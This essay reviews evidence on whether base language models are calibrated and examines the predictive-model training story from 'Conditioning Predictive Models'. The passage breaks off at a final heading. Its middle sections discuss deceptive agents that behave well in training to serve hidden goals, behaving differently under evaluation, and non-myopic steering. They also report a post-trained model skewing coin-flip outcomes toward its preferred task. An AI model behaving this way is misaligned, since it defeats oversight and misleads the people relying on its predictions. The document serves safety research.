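# Do base language models behave as calibrated predictors? The evidence and what it means for predictive-model training stories

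## What predictive-model training stories assume about a base model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large collection of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning. A base model has no fixed style of its own and continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a court judgment.

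Some proposals for safe AI start from the base model. The reasoning is that if pretraining yields a system that predicts the world and has no aims of its own, people can safely use even a very capable one, as long as they are careful about what they ask it to predict. Whether pretraining produces such a system is partly an empirical question. One property researchers can measure is calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur.

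### Log loss and calibration

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training document, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss.

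Under this penalty the best policy is to report the true probabilities. Suppose that after a certain opening the text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and with "no" 30% of the time. A model that puts probability q on "yes" pays, on average,

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7. It rises to 0.693 if the model hedges at 0.5, and to 0.765 if it is overconfident at 0.9, because the occasional "no" then adds a very large loss. With any number of possible tokens, the average loss is still lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If p is the true conditional distribution and q is the model's, the average loss equals H(p) + D(p‖q). The first term is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the two distributions and is zero only when q equals p. *Know When You're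 Wrong* (2026) uses this identity to argue that next-token training naturally promotes calibration, since the model's probabilities come to reflect frequencies in the training data.

The identity describes a model at the minimum possible loss, which real training doesn't reach because the network and its training text are finite. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a base model as an estimate of the distribution of its training text, and they note that a perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also prove that ordinary training should leave a model close to calibrated in one limited sense.

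Calibration can be illustrated with a weather forecaster, following Dawid (1982). A weak requirement is that the forecaster's average prediction should match the overall share of rainy days. Dawid's stricter requirement is that it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. Even the strict version requires little knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts are nearly useless because they don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

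A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, so a date sampled from it is nearly always wrong.

### Calibrated about text and calibrated about the world

The frequencies in the argument above are frequencies of text. Log loss rewards a model for matching how often people write something, and truth matters only insofar as it affects what they write. Suppose 30% of the documents that discuss some question repeat a myth. Given only the question, the ideal predictor of text states the myth 30% of the time. It is then calibrated about text but badly calibrated about the world, because it gives a false claim a 30% probability.

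The 30% applies only when the prompt gives no hint of what kind of document it comes from. Suppose that 100 documents discuss the question, 40 from gossip sites and 60 from reference works, and that 28 of the gossip documents and 2 of the reference documents repeat the myth. A good predictor that can tell which kind it is continuing should put about 70% on the myth in a gossip document and about 3% in a reference document. False statements cluster in real text too, though less strongly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked each mention of an event as certainly true, certainly false or neither. About 2.1% of the mentions that received a definite label were false. When one mention was false, another from the same article was false at about twice that rate. A text predictor therefore lowers its loss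 by keeping track of how reliable the current document is, so training can lead a base model to represent truth internally without making it prefer true statements.

Controlled experiments point the same way. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the total probability assigned to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that copied training frequencies would score 50%. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. The shortfall was mostly due to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, and with lengths matched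 the share rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model of 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Smaller models showed no such preference on this set of problems, though they also assign some probability to strings that never occurred, which lowers their scores.

The frequency of an error mattered a good deal. When one consistent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the models ranked the false solution above the true one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they did so in 90% of pairs. The exception was a false rule of a different construction, for which the models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, still far below the size of commercial models, and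 the clean measurements all come from mathematics. Within those limits, they suggest that a base model will reproduce a popular and internally consistent error at roughly the rate at which people write it, and scattered mistakes slightly less often than people make them.

Most calibration tests score a model against correct answers, so they measure calibration about the world, not about the training text. The two coincide on subjects where nearly every document agrees with the facts, and a good score there supports both. But on subjects that many documents get wrong, a model that does exactly what training rewards will look miscalibrated.

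### The story in *Conditioning Predictive Models*

A training story is an account of what a training process should produce and why. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger introduced the idea in his 2021 essay *How Do We Become Confident in the Safety of a Machine Learning System?* The story's training goal describes mechanistically how the finished model should work, and its training rationale gives reasons to expect that training will produce such a model. A proposal can fail because the goal is unsafe even when training achieves it, or because training produces a different kind of model that behaves the same way in tests.

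Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues wrote a training story for language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Their goal is a purely predictive model, whose outputs are its best predictions of what some data source would show. They would use it to predict what people doing difficult work, such as AI safety research, would produce in worlds without advanced AI. Their rationale is that pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals, may address the remaining risk.

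"Conditioning Predictive Models" calls the data source a camera. The term comes from an earlier thought experiment in which a system predicts the footage from a camera in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen showing a picture of it, the footage looks the same, so even a perfect prediction of the footage doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there. For a base model, the camera is the whole process that produced the training text, in which people wrote things, some of it reached the internet, and someone scraped, filtered and tokenised it. The model's predictions can't reveal anything that this process could not capture.

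A prompt then works as an observation made through the camera. The model infers what state of the world, and what sort of document, would most probably have produced that text, and predicts what follows. This is conditioning, and its results depend on the information the model already has. In the paper's example, a model with little information about Hubinger, given a prompt saying that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, might infer that Hubinger went home to family. If the model has data showing that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead.

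A base model might not work like this internally, and Hubinger and colleagues list eight alternatives. They set four aside because they doubt these would survive as models become more capable. They think a loose collection of heuristics would fall short because predicting people takes some optimisation. A generative model of token transitions and a simulator that picks one human at a time from a repertoire both lack a model of the surrounding world, which affects what people write. An agent that pursues a proxy such as grammatical correctness would eventually predict worse than a real predictor. They compare the other four with the structure they want by what each one tracks (its "camera", in a loose sense) and how it turns that into an output.

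| Internal structure | What it tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimising its log loss | What the training set contains, on the supposition that training is under way | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | Picks a policy for the whole period, and may predict badly now to make later text easier |
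| Deceptive agent | Whatever its own goal concerns, such as the number of paperclips | Picks the output that best serves that goal |
| General inductor | Every computable process that might have generated its data | Weights the processes by Bayes' rule and blends their predictions |
| Predictive model with a physical camera | A definite data-collection procedure in the world | Gives the most likely next observation |

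They most fear a deceptive agent, a model with some unrelated goal that predicts well during training only because good predictions serve that goal later. Their main argument against expecting one is that prediction is a simple goal. The usual argument for expecting deception assumes that the intended goal is complicated, so that training finds a simple selfish goal first. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a system that understands the world well, whereas "predict the next token" is short to specify once the system can model the world. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in that modelling, which a deceptive agent would have to do as well.

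Hubinger and colleagues then identify a weakness in this argument. A predictor also needs some specification of its camera, and the simplest one may be the general inductor's, which considers every possible source of its data. Such a system might conclude that its data come from a simulation and start predicting what the simulation would show. Ruling that out takes extra specification, which a deceptive agent doesn't need because it can work out at run time whichever camera suits its purposes. The simplicity argument is therefore inconclusive, and they claim only that this is the easiest version of the problem they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

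### Five assumptions and what would test them

The predictive-model story depends on five claims about base models. The paper states four of them and only implies the first, that the model's probabilities are calibrated. The story requires a distribution over continuations that reflects which states of the world would most likely have produced the prompt, and a plan built on sampling from that distribution needs the proportions to be right. If a model puts 5% on an AI having written a given research paper, about one sample in twenty will be a prediction of an AI's writing, and overconfidence would make that risk look smaller or larger than it is. A close match between the model's probabilities and outcomes, across the whole range and on text it has not seen, would be evidence for calibration, while consistent overconfidence would count against it if the tester has ruled out popular misconceptions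 as the cause. Good calibration would do little to distinguish the predictive model from its rivals, because an agent minimising its loss would also be calibrated, and so would a deceptive agent while it was behaving well.

Hubinger and colleagues state that a prompt works as an observation that the model conditions on. If so, details about a document's source should shift the model's predictions in the direction a sensible reader would expect, and by about the right amount. Uninformative details should shift them little. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a model a passage from an electromagnetism textbook altered so that space has seven dimensions. The model might continue with science fiction, with the original textbook unchanged, or with correct physics for seven dimensions. Continuing with the original textbook would be evidence against conditioning. Science fiction would not, since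 people rarely write such passages in earnest, and this makes the test harder to score. They also report that when GPT-3.5 was given a title promising a full solution to the problem of aligning AI, it continued with an explanation that no single solution exists. When the title presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research group in the field, it continued with the announcement of a solution. That fits conditioning, but GPT-3.5 had gone through post-training, so it is weak evidence about base models.

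The third assumption is that the camera is fixed and physical, for example "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The paper makes this an explicit part of the training goal. One proposed test is to tell a model that the internet no longer exists, or that someone has corrupted the data collection. If it keeps predicting ordinary documents, that would support a physical camera, whereas a drift towards whatever strange process might now be generating the text would suggest a general inductor. According to the paper, behaviour probably can't settle this, and the answer is more likely to come from interpretability. A strict end date makes the camera reassuringly definite, but it may also lead the model to treat any later-dated document as fiction. The paper's informal 2022 test of future-dated articles pointed weakly that way.

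Prediction must also be myopic, meaning that the model chooses each token as the best prediction at that point and never to make later tokens easier to predict. A model that broke this rule might steer a story into a repeated phrase, because repetition is easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't directly reward such steering, since the next token in a training document is fixed whatever the model outputs. Long generated passages that stay about as unpredictable as human writing would support myopia. A drift towards more predictable text would count against it, once more ordinary explanations were ruled out. For example, Hubinger and colleagues mention that the base model davinci tends to repeat itself when it always outputs the most probable token, but this may reflect the method of choosing tokens more than any steering. They propose a more direct test, which is to tell a model that people will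 carry out whatever experiment it predicts, and then see whether its predictions lean towards simple experiments. They also warn about the myopia assumption itself, because people plan ahead and a model that predicts them well must contain machinery for planning, which further training could put to other uses.

The last assumption is that pretraining will be slow to produce situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a language model and of whether it is in training, under test or in use. Deception requires this knowledge, but the paper argues that it contributes very little to predicting ordinary text. Scores near chance on questions about the model's own circumstances, with no rise as models grow, would support the assumption. A base model that could tell evaluation prompts from real web pages, and behaved differently with each, would count heavily against it. Fluent talk about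 being an AI would be weaker evidence against it, because a model can predict a character who understands the situation without using that knowledge itself. The paper does not present the safe period before situational awareness emerges as permanent, because this knowledge would eventually help a model predict how developers curate data, papers on machine learning, and text written by other AI systems or by the model itself.

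Hubinger and colleagues attach a caveat to their own list of behavioural markers that applies to all of these tests. A deceptive agent could produce whatever behaviour the tester hopes to see, so no purely behavioural test can show that deception is absent. Such tests may still detect its precursors, such as situational awareness or long-term goals. Signs of agency are also ambiguous, because a pure predictor will produce them whenever the prompt makes it predict an agent. They therefore recommend comparing the model's behaviour with how people behave on the same test. Although a clear failure can refute an assumption, passing many tests does not rule out a deceptive agent.

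### The predictor view restated

The predictor view is still in use at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe base models as predictive models that have learned to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They say that post-training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. They leave open how much this explains and set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own ends.

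Marks and colleagues also collect complicating evidence, meaning behaviour that no human-like character would show. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one contradicted itself over whether 3 + 5 = 8. Near-gibberish strings found by automated search can make models comply with harmful requests. They attribute these results to a simulator of limited ability that renders its character badly, much as a novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will pass the error on to a character. That may well be right, but this kind of explanation could fit almost any odd result, and it would be more convincing if it predicted which oddities to expect.

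Marks and colleagues also ran a coin-flip experiment that bears more directly on base models. In the prompt, a user says that a coin will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The prompt stops in the middle of the user's turn, just before the result, so the model is continuing someone else's words. In one example, where heads meant the liked task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the prompt, it consistently favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%, as a predictor of coin flips should. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a model remains a pure predictor after post-training. They also cite studies that found a small number of internal features in post-trained models with no counterpart in the base model, under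 1% of the total in one case.

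## Measuring calibration on one-token answers

The simplest test of calibration uses questions that a model can answer with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. The tester records the model's probability for each letter over many questions and compares these probabilities with how often the answers are right. Nobody has to judge the wording of an answer, and the test measures the same next-token probability that log loss acts on in training. The result still depends on the model, the prompt's layout and which probability the tester reads.

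### Which checkpoint counts as a base model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoint they release as "base" has often been trained on more than ordinary web text, because some developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict text in this stage, but from a smaller mix that the developers chose to improve particular skills.

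*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes midtraining in unusual detail. The base model first trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages, and then on a midtraining mix of 100 billion. About 6% of that mix is instruction data (example requests with answers), 8% is reasoning traces, in which an AI model works through a problem step by step, and 14% is questions and answers that AI models wrote. Part of that 14% is multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads. In a trial run, adding these questions raised the score on MMLU, the set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects that most calibration tests use, from 55.6% to 58.8%.

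OLMo 2, the previous generation, had a similar history. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its base models went through two stages of training, and the first took at least 90% of the computation. The second-stage collection, as listed in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), includes 17 billion tokens of instruction data and synthetic mathematics from two post-trained models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

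Midtraining still penalises the model for poor next-token predictions, so the argument that training rewards accurate probabilities still applies. But the text is different, and it now deliberately includes other models' output. A good score on MMLU may come from practice on exam questions with reliable answers, rather than from learning what people write in general, which is how the predictive-model story would explain it. AI-written text could also make calibration worse, since post-trained models tend to be overconfident and a base model that learns from their output may copy their certainty.

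A checkpoint from before midtraining is cleaner, but still not free of chatbot influence. The Olmo 3 developers kept instruction data out of the first stage, but they selected web pages with a quality filter whose positive examples included two collections of chatbot conversations. The pages also run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so some were probably written by AI. The cleanest experiment would score one model on the same questions before and after midtraining. Most of the recent measurements come from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and outsiders can't inspect their training text to see how much instruction data or AI-written text it contains.

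### Worked examples in place of a chat template

A base model given only a question may continue with a second question, a list of links or a forum argument, since all of these follow questions on the web. Testers therefore put several solved questions before the new one, in the same layout, and end the prompt just after "Answer:". This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt with no solved questions is called zero-shot. The examples are evidence that a letter should come next and that the document's answers are correct. If the model works by conditioning, the second matters as much as the first, because it shifts the prediction from what people generally say towards what an answer key would contain.

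Chat templates are a poor substitute because they mark the turns of a conversation with special tokens that the model didn't meet in pretraining. When the Olmo 3 developers tried leaving these tokens in the instruction data for midtraining, the resulting model kept producing them in its answers. It scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.4% without the tokens, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With the same template written in ordinary words, the score was 46.0%, so the damage came from the unfamiliar tokens, not the conversational layout. The developers then removed both the template and the special tokens from the final data, so a checkpoint can be unfamiliar with the chat format and still have seen instruction data.

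### Four ways to read out a probability

The most direct method is to take the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the next position and treat them as its confidence in the four answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) stress in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the model must see the options first. Otherwise its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and no single figure represents that answer. But with letters, the model only has to compare the given options, which it can do well without a sound estimate of whether any of them is right. Models also favour some letters regardless of the question.

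Kadavath and colleagues also used a measure called P(True). The prompt contains a question, one proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. They take the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as its confidence in the proposed answer. This method evaluates each answer separately and works for answers of any length, including those the model generated.

A tester can also run the model many times and count how often each answer appears. Sampling this way requires no special format, but it takes a lot of compute and gives imprecise estimates. With 30 samples, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A high share of correct answers can also overstate what the model knows. If the task is to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks whole numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time.

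The last method is to ask the model to state a percentage. For a base model, that percentage is more text to predict, so log loss rewards the model for matching the figures people write in such places. It does not tie the stated figure to the probability the model assigns to the answer itself. Percentages stated by chat models can also be poorly calibrated. In *are language models good at making predictions*, a test on prediction-market questions, events that GPT-4 gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time.

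In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced part of this overconfidence to reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They took pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. One reward model rated the worse answer higher in 231 of 2,968 pairs. When they attached a low confidence score to the better answer and a high one to the worse, the same reward model rated the worse answer higher in 1,754 of 2,952 pairs. Training against such a reward model teaches a language model to state high confidence whether or not it is warranted.

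### When the chance of "yes" measures confidence in "yes"

All the methods that read token probabilities assume that a model which is 70% sure of "yes" will output "yes" with probability 0.7. Log loss makes that the best policy, but other training objectives don't. Suppose the right answer is "yes" with probability p, the model outputs "yes" with probability q, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

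qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

The average reward is linear in q, so whenever p is above 0.5, it is highest at q = 1. At p = 0.7, a model that outputs "yes" 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, and one that always outputs "yes" gets 0.70. Both models have the same information, and the second is the better assistant for a user who wants the likelier answer, but its token probability no longer measures how likely the answer is to be right.

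Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If "yes" has a starting probability of 0.7, the expected rewards are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and β = 0.2, then the odds of "yes" rise from 2.3 to 17, a probability of about 95%. The answers stay in the same order, but their probabilities are exaggerated.

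Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, so in principle it could preserve calibration. But it trains on a much smaller and narrower set of answers, and in practice it hurts calibration too. Overconfident token probabilities in an assistant are therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned, and we can't infer much about an assistant from good calibration in its base model.

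### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy against its confidence. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

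Expected calibration error compresses the diagram into one number. It is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring its sign, averaged over the bins with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Consider a model that answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
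| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.04. The model was right 66 times, so another model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.66 would have a calibration error of zero, although its confidence would not help identify which answers to trust. The Brier score distinguishes the two models. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.186 and the constant one scores 0.224. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without a Brier score or a similar measure.

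The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If the tester merges the top two rows of the table into one wide bin, its average confidence is 0.75, and 60 of its 80 answers are right. The gap disappears because overconfidence at 0.9 cancels underconfidence at 0.6. Very small bins, by contrast, make even a perfectly calibrated model appear to have an error. In a bin of ten answers, each with a true 70% chance of being right, the share that is right will miss 0.7 by about 0.11 on average.

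Researchers calculate calibration error in several ways, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes some of them. Bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions. The calculation can cover every option or only the model's top choice, and a root-mean-square version gives large gaps more weight. Kadavath and colleagues draw their diagrams with all options but compute the error from top choices, which they say makes it larger. Errors from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. In every variant that weights bins by number of answers, the model can be badly wrong in a range with few predictions and the total will barely change. This matters for the predictive-model story because the plan of sampling research from a predictor depends on getting small probabilities right.

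### The first results, from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, the probabilities the largest model gave to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct when the options were labelled with letters. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five worked examples instead of only the question. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which requires the model to write out its chosen answer in full. Accuracy and calibration were not obviously related across tasks, and the largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions on which it did poorly.

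The model also did well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. This is a little surprising, since a pure predictor of text should give a popular myth a good deal of probability. The format may explain the result, because lettered options and an answer line make a question look like part of an exam, and exam keys repeat myths less often than conversation does. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate "the truth" from "what humans say", so we can't tell from this result which of the two the model was calibrated to.

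Calibration on lettered answers can depend on what the options are. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration on that option became much worse. The model gave it too little probability, and even 20 worked examples didn't help. The change made some questions ambiguous, but the vast majority should still have a definite answer, so a model with a good estimate of each option's chance of being right should have handled them.

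P(True) elicits that estimate directly, and the results were better. On a mix of right answers and randomly chosen wrong ones from BIG-Bench, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Rare but important outcomes fall in those ranges. The model had more trouble judging its own answers. P(True) for these stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated without examples, but became reasonably calibrated with 20. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped on short answers, but less on code and multi-step mathematics.

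Kadavath and colleagues then trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they would get a question right. They call this predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers gave 20 training examples labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". An extra output on the network learned to predict the label. P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other kinds of task it still partly separated the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were often far off, mostly too low. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it went from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt.

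P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at the trivia questions that just one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A answered correctly and 41% on those that only B did. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on those only A did. P(IK) therefore seems to reflect some knowledge specific to the model, but not much. It also requires extra training of the whole network, so it shows what a base model can learn about itself more than what pretraining alone provides.

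In the same experiments, a model after RLHF gave letter probabilities that looked badly overconfident, but dividing the scores behind them by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely fixed the problem on three different tests. With two possible answers, this lowers 95% to about 76%. One would expect this result if post-training had mainly exaggerated the base model's probabilities, as in the calculation with the drift penalty.

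OpenAI published a similar comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU and the model's probabilities for all four letters. Before post-training, the points lay almost on the diagonal, and the calibration error was 0.007. Post-training raised the error to 0.074. These two plots did much to establish the idea that base models are calibrated and assistants are not, but they cover only one model and one kind of question.

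### Measurements on current open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a fuller comparison of six open base models with their post-trained versions. They tested four read-outs on MMLU. For P(True) and the two verbal methods, they asked about each of a question's four options separately. The verbal scale has seven levels, from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table gives each base model's calibration error, and the last column gives the post-trained version's error on option letters under its chat template.

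| Base model | Option letter | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal scale | Option letter after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

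On option letters, every base model is better calibrated than its post-trained version. The average calibration error is 0.06 for base models and 0.22 for post-trained ones. Most of the increase comes from post-training rather than the chat template, since the post-trained models still average 0.19 without the template. Size helps less than it did in 2022. The larger Llama and Qwen models are only slightly better calibrated than the smaller ones, and the larger Gemma is clearly worse.

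The other columns show how much measured calibration depends on how the tester gets the model's confidence. The same base model can have a calibration error of a few points when the tester reads the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, and 40 or 50 points when it has to state a percentage. Someone who only asked base models how sure they were would conclude that pretraining produces wildly overconfident systems.

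A model can have a low calibration error on P(True) without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. One option in four is right, so a model that gave every option 25% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B has an error of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.188, so its P(True) hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and its error is low because it gives most options a probability near 25%. Llama 3.1 70B has a similar error but a Brier score of 0.099, which reflects knowledge of the answers. A similar comparison explains the stated percentages. A model that stated 71% for every option would have an error of 0.46 and a Brier score of 0.40, and the Gemma 3 4B base model scored 0.46 and 0.39, so it seems to state much the same percentage whatever the answer is.

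Other recent measurements mostly agree about the effect of post-training. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) plots several open models on MMLU and finds visible overconfidence after instruction tuning, whichever instruction data the developers used. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares many measures of uncertainty and finds that several degrade after instruction tuning. Option-letter probability was the most volatile measure. It was well calibrated for most models, but for the instruction-tuned versions of all the Llama 2 and Mistral models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. On one of the question sets, every model had an error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure, but this is a generous standard because a tester can only pick the best measure after seeing the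 answers.

This evidence relies heavily on MMLU, which has been public for years and which developers try to do well on. Results are weaker on less familiar material. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort 500 user requests by what the user wanted, with no worked examples, and took confidence from the tokens of the label that the model wrote. The base model was better calibrated than its instruction-tuned version in five of eight pairs and worse in the other three. The base version of Qwen2.5-3B had a calibration error of 0.22, compared with 0.085 after tuning, and the Llama 3.1 8B base model had an error of 0.40.

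That doesn't refute the results on exam questions. Without examples, a base model has little information about which labels or layout to expect, and a label of several tokens brings back the problem of alternative wordings. Instruction tuning helps with both. But the result limits the general claim that base models are calibrated. The evidence for errors below 0.1 comes from questions with lettered options in familiar subjects, but the predictive-model story depends on good probabilities for prompts unlike anything in the training text. An option-letter test on questions written after a model's training cutoff would be more informative than another run of MMLU.

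### Repairing an assistant with its base model

If post-training makes a model's probabilities less reliable but the base model's are still good, a developer could use the base model's instead. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The post-trained model answers the question. The base model is then given the question and the answer, and its average probability for the answer's tokens is the confidence score. The procedure requires no labelled answers and doesn't change the post-trained model's output.

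On MMLU, it cut the calibration error from 0.11–0.26 to 0.04–0.05, in line with the letter results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. On TriviaQA, where the models write their own short answers, the error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama and from 0.21 to 0.03 for OLMo 2. Larger base models had lower errors. For Qwen2.5, the error on TriviaQA was 0.11 at 7 billion parameters and 0.04 at 72 billion.

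The base model was less well calibrated on three other sets of written questions. On Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD, its confidence was off by 0.16 to 0.32. This is poor calibration, though usually better than that of the assistant's own probabilities, which were off by 0.36 to 0.60. Part of the error probably comes from the score, which is an average over tokens and not the probability that the answer is right. If an answer has four easy tokens predicted at 0.99 and one guessed name at 0.2, the average is 0.83, although the answer is probably wrong. For the same reason, part of the success on TriviaQA may be a coincidence, with the models' accuracy on those questions happening to match their usual average token probability.

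Tan and colleagues also built a version that needs less compute because it doesn't run the whole base model. They trained a single linear map from the post-trained model's last-layer activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its output) to those of the base model, then applied the base model's output layer. The average error across all the tests was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for the full method. A map trained on one set of questions worked about as well on the others, but a standard correction that rescales the post-trained model's probabilities using labelled answers got worse by about 0.09 on a new set.

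OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, so researchers can measure how calibration changes from one stage to the next. On TriviaQA, the error of the model's own probabilities was 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.20 after preference training and 0.21 after reinforcement learning. The linear map reduced it to between 0.03 and 0.06 at every stage. Much of what the base model would have predicted can therefore be recovered from the assistant's activations, even though its output probabilities no longer show it. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training reshapes a predictor more than it replaces one, at least for short factual answers.

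## Measuring calibration on answers written in full

When a model writes its answer in full, the probability of that answer can be split among several strings of tokens. A base model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it gives these strings probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%, it has an 80% chance of answering Paris, but none of its token probabilities need be near 80%. The first token doesn't reliably indicate the answer either, because "It" and "The" can also begin an answer of Rome.

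In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated the total probability a model gives to all wordings with the same meaning, and tested whether that total is calibrated. They found that base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately, but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reason first. They also proposed a theory of why pretraining should produce calibration, which implies where calibration should fail, including on kinds of question that nobody has tested.

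### From fifty samples to one confidence

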